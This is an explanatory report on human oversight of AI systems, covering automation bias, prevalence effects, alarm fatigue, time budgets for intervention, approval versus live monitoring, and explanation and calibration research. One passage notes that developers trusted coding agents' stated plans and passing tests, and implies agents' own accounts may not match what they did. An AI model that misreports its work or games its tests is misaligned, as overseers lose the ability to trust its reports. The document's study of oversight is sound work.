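An overseer's targets are the machine's errors, which become rarer as the machine improves. Suppose a hospital tests its overseers on outputs of which half are wrong, and they miss 10 per cent of the errors. In daily use only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, so the hospital expects overseers to miss one error per 1,000 outputs. If their miss rate is four times higher in daily use, they will miss four. A better tool can still make patients safer overall, but the human check would catch a smaller share of errors than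 the test suggested. Applying the factor of four here is an extrapolation, because people in the experiment searched for objects in images rather than checking a machine's output.

This effect also has competing explanations. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) attributed many of the misses to hasty responses and reported that they were easy to reduce. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches at 10 and 50 per cent prevalence among 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention. A chance to correct an answer would help people who responded too quickly, but it would do little for those whose attention had wandered.

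### When the machine's answer sways the person

People in those experiments searched without a machine's advice. Such advice can cause automation bias, which includes missing a problem because the machine did not report it. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI tool. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

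Automation bias is harder to prove outside the laboratory. In 2017 Durham Constabulary in England introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they often followed the tool. This alone doesn't prove bias, because the officers may have had good reasons to agree with it. The mammogram study is stronger evidence because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong.

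The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would prevent an AI tool from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 consecutive choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

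About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told both AI groups how their tool treated these characteristics, and warned the "generic" group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

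Despite the warning, participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Participants who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The fair AI didn't remove the nationality bias, and the generic AI influenced choices against Italian applicants.

However, participants didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that applicant about 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the advice still changed who suffered discrimination, so an organisation can't assume that sceptical staff will protect applicants from a biased tool.

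Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, but their analysis only partly supports this. Personal preferences influenced participants' choices to the same extent with either AI as without one, so the tools neither restrained nor amplified their prejudices.

The experiment shows that putting a professional in charge does not alone prevent discrimination. It is weaker evidence about overseers whose job is to prevent discrimination, because participants' pay rewarded choosing good performers and the generic AI's predictions were more accurate (about 91 per cent, against 85 per cent for the fair AI). In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. Sterz and colleagues would say that such overseers lack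 fitting intentions. Evidence from real recruitment is still limited. Kaya and Bogers (2026) report that few experiments compare the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

Catching errors is useful only if the overseer introduces fewer new ones. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

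On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The results varied widely and depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when the people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

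In two tasks from a single research team, people and AI together outperformed either alone only when people were more accurate than the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When classifying images of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision.

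AI systems have improved greatly since mid-2023. Where a system has become more accurate than the people who check it, the meta-analysis suggests that giving them the final say is now more likely to lower accuracy. But most of these experiments tested average performance on routine cases, so they don't show what a person contributes when a system fails in a way nobody expected, which is one of the main reasons for having an overseer.

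Research on control rooms has produced similar findings. When automation is reliable, people and machines together perform better as the degree of automation rises, and operators who second-guess it can add delays and errors. Suppose the network controller makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. An engineer catches 60 of the wrong ones but also blocks 3 per cent of the 9,900 correct ones, which is 297. The number of bad outcomes rises from 100 to 337. To avoid increasing it, the engineer would have to block no more than about 0.6 per cent of the correct decisions. This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. If a missed error cuts off emergency calls and a wrongly blocked reroute only slows a backup, the engineer may still do more good than harm.

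*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, September 2026), a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis, is more optimistic. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions that included such feedback. Explanations of the AI's output were associated with better joint results when participants also received feedback (g = 0.30) and worse results when they didn't (g = −0.31). The first estimate is uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. No study varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

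In medicine, most studies report benefits from combining people and AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. These benefits needn't contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, because a doctor with an AI tool can do better than a doctor alone and still do worse than the tool alone.

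### Does requiring oversight make matters worse?

In 2022 the technology policy scholar Ben Green used evidence of this kind to criticise laws that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people generally can't do what these laws expect of them. The laws therefore give false reassurance about flawed systems, which agencies can then adopt without fixing the flaws. When a system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

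One reply to Green is that the laws fail because organisations implement oversight badly. Gaube and colleagues accept that poor oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm. They argue for designing the technology, the training and the organisation together, with clear duties and enough time. This would answer Green if it made overseers good enough, but there is little evidence that it does. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor the AI's stated confidence improved joint performance on average, and the more hopeful result on feedback is only a correlation.

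Another reply is to make institutions responsible for oversight, as Green himself recommends. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, likewise calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system. An institution can examine thousands of decisions together and find a pattern of discrimination that a single recruiter could not see in 12 choices.

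Institutions can also lack the power to intervene. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Green's argument is strongest against laws that accept a person's presence as sufficient protection. It is weaker against a rule that requires providers to show that oversight works, which is one way to read Article 14. It also doesn't follow that removing the overseer would be safer, because a flawed system would then run without any check.

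### What helps, and what it costs

Breaks and feedback have some of the oldest evidence behind them. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or information about their own performance reduced or eliminated the decline in people's attention. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Someone else has to monitor during the longer breaks. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so providers that rely on a warning about automation bias may find that it doesn't work.

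The prevalence effect is harder to counter. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only one, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased the detection of rare targets, and it also caused more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that scattering known targets among the real cases, and telling people afterwards whether they had found them, also reduced misses. The benefit for each kind of target depended on how often that kind appeared. Planting obvious bleeds among a hospital's scans may therefore do little to help people detect faint ones.

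Planted cases also take up reading time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling overseers promptly which errors were planted might prevent that loss of trust.

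Feedback on real decisions requires someone to establish the right answer. A hospital can compare the CT tool's flags with later scans and diagnoses, although this takes days or weeks. An employer rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done, so its feedback covers only the people it hired.

A more direct defence against automation bias is to make people judge a case before they see the machine's answer. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 participants, along with two other designs, one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion and one that made them ask for it. As a group, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation, but this pooled result doesn't show how much judging first contributed. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

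Judging first also takes time, because the person does the whole task and then compares the answers. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. With the CT tool, a radiologist could read each scan before the marked regions appear, but that reading would not be fully independent. The tool has already moved suspicious scans up the list, so the radiologist can tell from a scan's position whether the tool found it suspicious. The method is impractical for the network controller in live operation, because an engineer would need to work out a reroute before each ten-second cycle ends.

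## When should a human approve, watch or review afterwards?

Approval beforehand, live monitoring and later review differ most clearly in what happens if the overseer does nothing. With approval beforehand, the system does not act. With live monitoring, the action goes ahead unless the overseer stops it. With later review, the action has already happened, so the overseer can only repair any damage and change what the system does next.

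The arrangements correspond to neighbouring levels on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation (1978), which Gil and colleagues reproduce. At level 5 the computer acts if a human approves, at level 6 it gives the human plenty of time to stop it, and at level 7 it does the whole job and then reports. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) object that such scales treat the step from approval to veto as just another increment. They compare approval to a gate and a veto to a switch. The difference matters most when the overseer is absent. If the engineer on duty falls asleep, a network controller that needs approval stops rerouting, while one that only allows a veto carries on.

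| Arrangement | If the overseer does nothing | Usual term | Example for the CT tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | No action | In the loop | A draft report stays in the system until a radiologist signs it |
| Live monitoring | The action proceeds | On the loop | The tool reorders the queue, and a radiologist can move a scan back |
| Later review | It has already happened | Over the loop | A senior radiologist audits last month's missed bleeds |

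The usual terms are less reliable than the second column. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review overall performance, but Baum and Laux count periodic review as "on the loop". A contract that specifies a "human on the loop" may therefore leave it unclear whether anyone can stop an action in time. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. Real-time oversight covers approval and live monitoring of single outputs, systemic oversight is mostly later review of many cases, and compliance oversight can happen live or afterwards.

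Approval protects people only if the approver really judges each case, even though it looks like the strictest arrangement. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes routine approval as no oversight at all. Baum and Laux go further and argue that someone whose approval the process needs is part of the process, and becomes an overseer only by also monitoring it from outside. Their argument is about definitions, but in practice it means that a hospital whose radiologists sign every report still needs someone else to look for patterns in what they sign.

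### Is there enough time to intervene?

Live monitoring works only if the overseer can finish intervening before the harm occurs. Engineers can check this by adding up the steps:

time budget > alert delay + noticing + diagnosis + decision + execution

Chemical engineers use a similar method. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) estimate the time available to respond by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the danger limit by the rate of change. One of their alarms sounds when gas leaving a compressor reaches 80°C, and the limit is 120°C. If the temperature rose by 4 degrees a minute (an invented rate), the operator would have ten minutes. Because real processes rarely change at a steady rate, Akintoye and Harrow checked their estimates by simulating three faults in a xylene plant. All three left the operator much less time than the 20 to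 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends as a minimum for safety alarms, so they concluded that these alarms could not count as effective safeguards.

The same calculation works for the network controller, again with invented figures. As before, the south link has only half its recorded capacity, but this time the controller moves traffic onto it gradually, adding 1 per cent of the recorded capacity each minute. The link starts at 30 per cent of that capacity and is full at 50, so calls start to drop after 20 minutes. An alarm compares the routers' readings with the controller's figures whenever traffic moves, so the first sign is detectable at the start.

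| Step | Engineer at the console (minutes) | Engineer on call at home (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert delay | 2 | 2 |
| Noticing | 1 | 5 |
| Diagnosis | 7 | 10 |
| Decision | 2 | 2 |
| Execution, until traffic settles | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 22 |

Live monitoring works during the day, with five minutes to spare, but fails at night with the same software and alarm. Even the daytime margin is thin, because the engineer has 18 minutes after the alert delay, which is less than the chemical industry's minimum.

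Average response times can make a time budget look safer than it is. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take back control from an automated car. In one analysis of 520 cases, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Because some drivers need far longer than the mean, Liang and colleagues recommend adding a buffer to the predicted time. The buffer averaged 6 seconds in the studies they compared. If the time budget is much longer, drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

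The alert delay is often the part that designers can shorten. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) describes the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman. The car detected her six seconds before impact but did not identify the need for emergency braking until 1.3 seconds before. Its designers had disabled emergency braking in that situation and had not built the system to alert the driver. An alert at 1.3 seconds would have been too late for an average driver, but one at six seconds would have given the driver some chance to brake or steer away.

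The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies the same reasoning in its 2007 guidance on what plant staff do by hand during a fire. It wants extra time allowed for problems that a drill cannot fully reproduce, such as smoke, a locked door or a stiff valve wheel. It also wants at least one randomly selected crew to perform the actions in a timed demonstration. *ATIM* (2026) points out that a confusing control-room interface can also use up the operator's margin.

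### When the system acts in 50 milliseconds

Some controllers act too fast for anyone to check individual actions. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) describes mobile networks in which software adjusts the use of radio capacity within 10 milliseconds to 1 second, under policies from a slower controller. If one of these controllers acted in 50 milliseconds and a wrong action immediately cut off a call, nobody could intervene in time. Even the fastest average response time in the driver studies, 0.69 seconds, is almost 14 times as long. Better displays and training cannot make people fast enough, so people can only set operating limits in advance and review the results.

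They can set those limits through the slower controller. According to *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales* (2026), an operator's intent enters the network there, and an application turns it into a policy for the fast controller. For example, the policy might forbid the fast controller to take capacity from emergency calls. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reports a similar proposal for autonomous weapons, called "boxed autonomy", in which a person confines the system to a set operational area.

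Baum and Laux use a car's emergency brake to make the same point. Nobody can correct the brake while it is acting, but someone may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. They count this adjustment as human involvement in a running system only if people can inspect the results and revise the setting; otherwise, they count it as part of the design.

Useful review needs records of what happened after each action. *SoK* (2026), a paper on network control loops, distinguishes a radio station's acknowledgement of a command from a later change in measured performance. A reviewer who saw only the acknowledgements would know that the commands arrived, but not whether callers got a better connection.

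Fast actions don't always cause fast harm, however. If thousands of 50-millisecond decisions slowly drained capacity from one district over half an hour, an engineer would have no time to veto individual decisions but could notice the trend and pause the controller. The time budget therefore depends on how quickly harm develops.

### How many cases can one person check?

An overseer may have enough time to check any one case but not all of them. Suppose a radiologist must approve 500 AI results in an eight-hour day. That leaves 57.6 seconds for each result, even with no breaks. If a proper check takes four minutes, one radiologist can check 120 results a day, so the hospital needs five radiologists to check all 500.

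The radiologist could instead check a random sample of 120 of the 500 results. This would show how often the tool is wrong, but each error would have a 76 per cent chance of escaping review. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) recommends calling people in only when specific conditions occur, because constant intervention would cancel out the efficiency gains. If such a rule selected 25 results, the radiologist would have about 19 minutes for each. The protection would depend on how well the rule picks out errors, because nobody would look at the other 475.

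Alerts that arrive together cause the same problem. After the two-minute delay, the engineer at the console needs 13 minutes for each alert. If two faults start at once, the engineer finishes the second after 28 minutes, eight minutes too late. A company that expects several simultaneous faults has to calculate the time budget for all of them.

### Severity, reversibility and the quality of the check

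When time and staffing allow more than one arrangement, the choice depends largely on the consequences of a mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that AI agents always ask for approval before irreversible actions, such as deleting files, sending emails or making purchases, but generally not before reading files or searching the web. It also recommends closer scrutiny of actions that are new, are expensive or affect other people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests combining arrangements and reserving approval for cases that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people.

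The possibility of serious harm is a reason to require human approval only when waiting is safe. If the CT tool needed permission before it moved a suspected bleed up the list, the patients who most needed a quick reading would wait longer. It makes more sense to let the tool reorder the queue by itself and have a doctor decide on surgery, because an operation is much harder to undo than a change in the queue.

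Approval is also more useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Finding good routes through a large network is hard, but an engineer can quickly check whether the proposed routes would overload any link. When the tool doesn't flag a CT scan, however, the radiologist has to read the whole scan to be sure it hasn't missed a bleed. Approval therefore saves little work if the radiologist reads the whole scan, and adds little protection if they don't.

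Even an easy check fails if the overseer relies on the same faulty information as the system. An engineer who saw only the controller's map would approve the bad move to the south link, but a separate reading from the router would reveal the mistake.

Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the person overseeing a system could, in principle, reach the same judgment without it. They describe an intensive care clinician who has used a warning system for so long that its predictions have reshaped the clinician's own sense of danger. This clinician can still override an alert but may share the system's blind spots. A hospital could reduce that risk by having someone who doesn't use the system review a sample of cases.

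### Changing the arrangement during operation

An organisation can switch between arrangements. DroneResponse, a rescue system from Abraham and colleagues, sends out several drones to look for people, for example in a river. The researchers propose a drone that normally acts alone but requests human confirmation when its vision model seems unreliable.

The drone's software checks the model's confidence score for having found a person and whether the model is reliable under the current conditions. It estimates reliability by running the model several times with different parts switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. It also compares the scene, including the weather, with the images used in training.

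If stated confidence is high enough and the model seems reliable, the drone starts tracking the person and notifies the operator. If confidence is high enough but the model seems unreliable, the drone sends an urgent alert and asks for permission to track. If confidence falls in a lower band, it sends a low-priority alert and carries on with its current task.

In their example, the drone detects a possible victim in snow with a confidence of 0.43, just above the threshold of 0.4. Because the training images included too little snow, the drone asks the operator before it switches from searching to tracking. The operator can confirm the sighting, reject it or request more images. Oversight has moved from live monitoring to approval for this one decision. If several drones send more requests than the operator can answer at once, the system puts the most important alerts first, and the other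 drones act autonomously until the operator catches up.

This proposal is for situations in which people have time to respond. Abraham and colleagues had built parts of it, but had not tested the thresholds or the complete system. All of the rules start with a possible sighting, so if snow causes the model to miss a person completely, the drone flies on without alerting the operator. A safer version might alert the operator to the snow itself, so that someone watches the video or sends a search team. Waiting for permission is also risky, because a drone that keeps searching while the operator is busy may lose sight of a real victim.

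### What if no arrangement works?

In some cases, people cannot approve actions in time, live monitoring also fails the time-budget test, and review would come only after serious harm. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when meaningful oversight is unachievable. The draft European standard has clauses on reaction time and infeasibility. The nuclear industry has faced a similar problem.

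In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged the cables of both main and backup safety equipment. US rules later required plants to separate such cables or protect them with fire barriers. In the early 1990s a widely used barrier material turned out not to withstand fire for as long as required. Instead of replacing it, some plants relied on staff to operate equipment by hand during a fire, without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 2002 the NRC told the industry that this broke the rules.

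Under the NRC's later guidance, plants should not rely on a manual action until a crew has demonstrated it within the available time. If the demonstration fails, the plant can try to make the action faster, for example by storing tools where the crew needs them or dividing the work among more people. It can also return to physical barriers and automatic fire suppression. A more realistic calculation may show that the crew has more time than the plant first assumed, but a plant under pressure to avoid new barriers has a motive to reach that result.

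Companies with autonomic systems can follow the same order. They should first try to speed up the alert and the overseer's response. If that fails, they can narrow the operating limits, slow the system down or decide not to deploy it. Narrower limits could let the network controller move backups and video calls but never emergency calls, so that a bad decision does less harm.

Slowing the controller down can create a time budget where none existed. At normal speed, it would have moved all 30 percentage points of traffic to the south link in one ten-second cycle. A limit of one point per minute gives the engineer 20 minutes, but it also means the overloaded north link takes about a quarter of an hour to fall below 80 per cent. If slower action makes the controller useless and narrower limits still allow severe, irreversible harm, the company should not deploy it. Bainbridge reached the same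 conclusion about industrial plants.

Following this rule can mean losing real benefits. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) warns that oversight may slow urgent decisions in emergency medicine. Patients get no benefit from a CT tool that finds bleeds faster than an overstretched night shift if the hospital keeps it switched off. Human operators could not work fast enough to manage a mobile network's radio capacity.

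But the rule doesn't require a person to be able to stop every action. An emergency brake that the driver cannot veto can be acceptable if its limits are set in advance, its test results are strong and its actions are reviewed later. The hospital should also compare the CT tool with current care, including the delays. It shouldn't count a radiologist with 58 seconds per case as a safeguard that justifies weaker testing.

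The objection is strongest when the automated function is tightly limited and supported by good evidence. Several people interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) expect to move from approval to live monitoring as confidence in the automation grows. The objection is much weaker when the company has little evidence about how the system fails and relies on the overseer to make up for that.

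## What must the overseer be able to see and understand?

A radiologist can override the CT tool only after recognising that its output is wrong, and an engineer can pause the network controller only after seeing a sign of trouble. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather cues until the evidence justifies intervening. They identify three preconditions: the right information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. Each needs its own remedy, because a louder alarm doesn't help if no sensor records the fault, and making a reading easier to see doesn't help an overseer who misinterprets it.

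### Making the information available

Gaube and colleagues list cues such as outputs that depart from their usual pattern, violations of the field's rules, disagreement with an outside benchmark, and conditions that differ from those in the training data. Overseers can't use these cues if the system hides them, delivers them late or scatters them across several programs.

The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, turns existing research into general requirements that engineers can adapt to their own system. Several requirements concern observability, meaning that people can see what the system is doing and why. In one example, an autonomous telescope closes its dome and notifies the user that it did so because of high wind, which is likely to continue. Others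 concern predictability, meaning that people can see what the system will do next. Auto-GCAS, which pulls an aircraft up before it hits the ground, shows the pilot two chevrons that move together as the automatic manoeuvre approaches and touch when it begins.

A display for the network controller could include five kinds of information.

| What to show | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Current goal and next action | Keep links below 80 per cent; next, move backups to south | The notice arrives too late for the engineer to act |
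| Operating limits | The controller may act alone after one link failure, but not two | The display lists the limits but doesn't show when the controller has passed them |
| Input quality | The age of each capacity record, and any router that has stopped reporting | A missing reading looks like a normal one |
| Log | The readings, plan, action and result of each cycle | Entries about one event sit in three programs with different clocks |
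| Independent evidence | Link loads and capacities as the routers measure them | The second source copies its data from the first |

An overseer can learn little about a system's operating limits from a single accuracy figure. The guide gives the example of a targeting system that is 98 per cent accurate in dry weather and 93 per cent accurate in rain. If it rained a fifth of the time, the average would be 97 per cent, and the overseer couldn't tell from it that errors were more than three times as common in rain. McDermott and colleagues therefore want systems to show how reliable they are in different conditions, and when people should watch them more closely.

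They also want systems to show a calculation's assumptions, anything it left out, and the date of the latest update. An old date beside the south link's capacity might have prompted an engineer to check it. But the date alone wouldn't have proved the record wrong, so the display also needs the routers' own measurements.

Overseers may neglect such independent evidence when the system's own account is convenient. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A record of the commands the agent ran would be better evidence, provided the agent didn't write it.

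### Getting the overseer to notice

People can miss a cue on the screen because the interface is cluttered, the cue disappears too quickly, or they are tired or poorly trained. McDermott and colleagues recommend displays that people can scan for anomalies without doing mental arithmetic. For example, a graph of the south link's load against its measured capacity would show how much capacity is left and how fast it is shrinking.

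Nobody can watch such a graph all day, so the system also needs alarms. Even a good alarm will mostly be false if faults are rare. Suppose the controller makes 10,000 reroutes in a month, of which 20 are bad. The alarm detects 95 per cent of the bad reroutes and also goes off for 2 per cent of the good ones. That makes 19 real alarms and about 200 false ones, so only 9 per cent of the alarms are real. In general:

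share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of reroutes that are bad (0.002), d is the share of bad reroutes that the alarm detects (0.95), and f is the share of good reroutes that set it off (0.02). Raising d to 1 would hardly change the result, because good reroutes outnumber bad ones by about 500 to one. Cutting f to 0.002 would leave about 20 false alarms, and roughly half of all alarms would then be real. However, engineers often reduce false alarms by raising the alarm's threshold, which also makes it miss more bad reroutes.

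Hospitals have the same problem with tools that detect bleeding. Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, tested one on 844 emergency head scans from a Danish hospital, 63 of which showed bleeding. The tool flagged 55 of the bleeds but also 203 scans without bleeding, so 79 per cent of its flags were false. A first-year radiology resident found 60 of the bleeds and raised 72 false alarms. In some earlier studies of the tool, about half the scans showed bleeding. At the Danish error rates, more than three-quarters of the tool's flags on such a set would have been right.

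The Danish scans date from 2021, and the vendor has since released a newer version. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, report better results for a prototype from Siemens Healthineers, which raised 294 correct flags and 101 false ones on 2,960 scans from a German hospital. But a tool can classify most scans correctly and still raise many false flags. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* describes one that correctly classified at least 90 per cent of scans with bleeding and at least 90 per cent of those without, yet only 57 per cent of its flags were right.

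Too many false alarms lead to alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, between 86 and 99.5 per cent of alarms from patient monitors are false, and intensive care nurses face 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Some nurses ignore alarms or switch them off, and the US Food and Drug Administration has attributed deaths to alarm fatigue.

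Priority levels seem to help staff respond quickly to the most urgent alarms, even when alarms are frequent. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments, with one every 30 seconds on average at the busier sites. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. A one-second increase in response time was associated with 128 extra alarms an hour for high-severity alarms, but only about five for low-severity ones. These are correlations, and staff can confirm an alarm without helping the patient.

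The network controller should prioritize alerts by the possible harm and the time left to prevent it. A link that carries emergency calls and will fill up in ten minutes should come before one that is already full but carries only backups. The timing of an alert should also depend on what the overseer is doing. In an example from McDermott and colleagues, an automated assistant immediately reports a missed step in a life-critical procedure, but holds back new sensor information for two minutes until the procedure is over.

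The system can also group alarms with a common cause. If a wrong capacity record triggered an alarm in every ten-second cycle, the engineer would get 360 alarms an hour for one fault. A single alert with a counter would be easier to handle, though it could hide a second fault that produces the same alarm.

### What explanations improve

After noticing a cue, the overseer has to judge what it means. Gaube and colleagues suggest supporting this judgment with training, clear standards for what counts as a problem, and feedback on past decisions. Designers often add explanations of the system's output, but these are better at persuading people to accept correct advice than at helping them reject wrong advice.

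Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles in each of 200 missions. A program recommended one of them and was right 75 per cent of the time. In half the missions, the display also showed how the program had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. With this fuller display, students accepted correct advice more often (91 per cent of the time, compared with 86 without it) and decided about a second faster. But they rejected wrong advice about equally often with and without it (73 and 72 per cent), although they could have found the program's mistakes by checking the fuller display against the map.

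*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern with an AI that was also right 75 per cent of the time. Participants who saw only its overall advice chose correctly whether to follow it in 61.8 per cent of cases. With more detailed advice and explanations, this rose to 66.9 per cent, but only because they followed the AI more often. Across all versions, participants overrode 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the correct advice. They would have reached 75 per cent by always following the AI, but an overseer who did that would catch no errors.

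Fluent explanations can make errors harder to catch. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw only the AI's predictions relied on correct ones more than on wrong ones. Explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and average accuracy didn't improve.

Other experiments found little effect in either direction. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with an AI's help. They agreed with it 56.6 per cent of the time when they saw explanations of its fairness and 58.9 per cent when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that the type of explanation changed neither people's confidence in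 their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

Explanations are more useful when they give people something they can check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. In a question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12 per cent.

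The CT tool's marked regions fit this pattern. A radiologist can quickly see when a marked spot is a calcification rather than a bleed. In the Danish study, calcifications and thickened membranes around the brain accounted for nearly two-thirds of the false flags, so training on these lookalikes would be worthwhile. But the marks don't help with bleeds that the tool misses.

### What a stated confidence of 90 per cent means

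Many AI tools attach a confidence score to each output. These scores are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are right, so about 90 of every 100 outputs marked 90 per cent should be right. If only 70 are right, the tool is overconfident. A hospital, for example, can check this by grouping past outputs by score and comparing them with the final diagnoses. It needs enough cases, because even a perfectly calibrated tool could by chance get anywhere from 84 to 96 right out of 100.

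Calibration describes groups of outputs, so it doesn't show which individual outputs are wrong. A tool that was right on nine scans in ten and gave every output a confidence score of 90 per cent would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help anyone choose which scans to check.

Calibration also depends on how common bleeding is among the patients. Suppose a vendor calibrates the CT tool on a set in which half the scans show bleeding. Of 1,000 scans that the tool marks as 90 per cent likely to show bleeding, 900 do and 100 don't. At a hospital where only one scan in ten shows bleeding, there are nine scans without bleeding for every scan with it, instead of one. If the scans are otherwise similar, the tool will now give the 90 per cent mark to 100 scans without bleeding for every 100 with it, so the actual likelihood is 50 per cent. Developers can correct for this if they know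 the local rate. The rates can differ widely in practice. Bleeding appeared in 35 per cent of the training scans for the Siemens prototype but only about 11 per cent of the scans at the German hospital.

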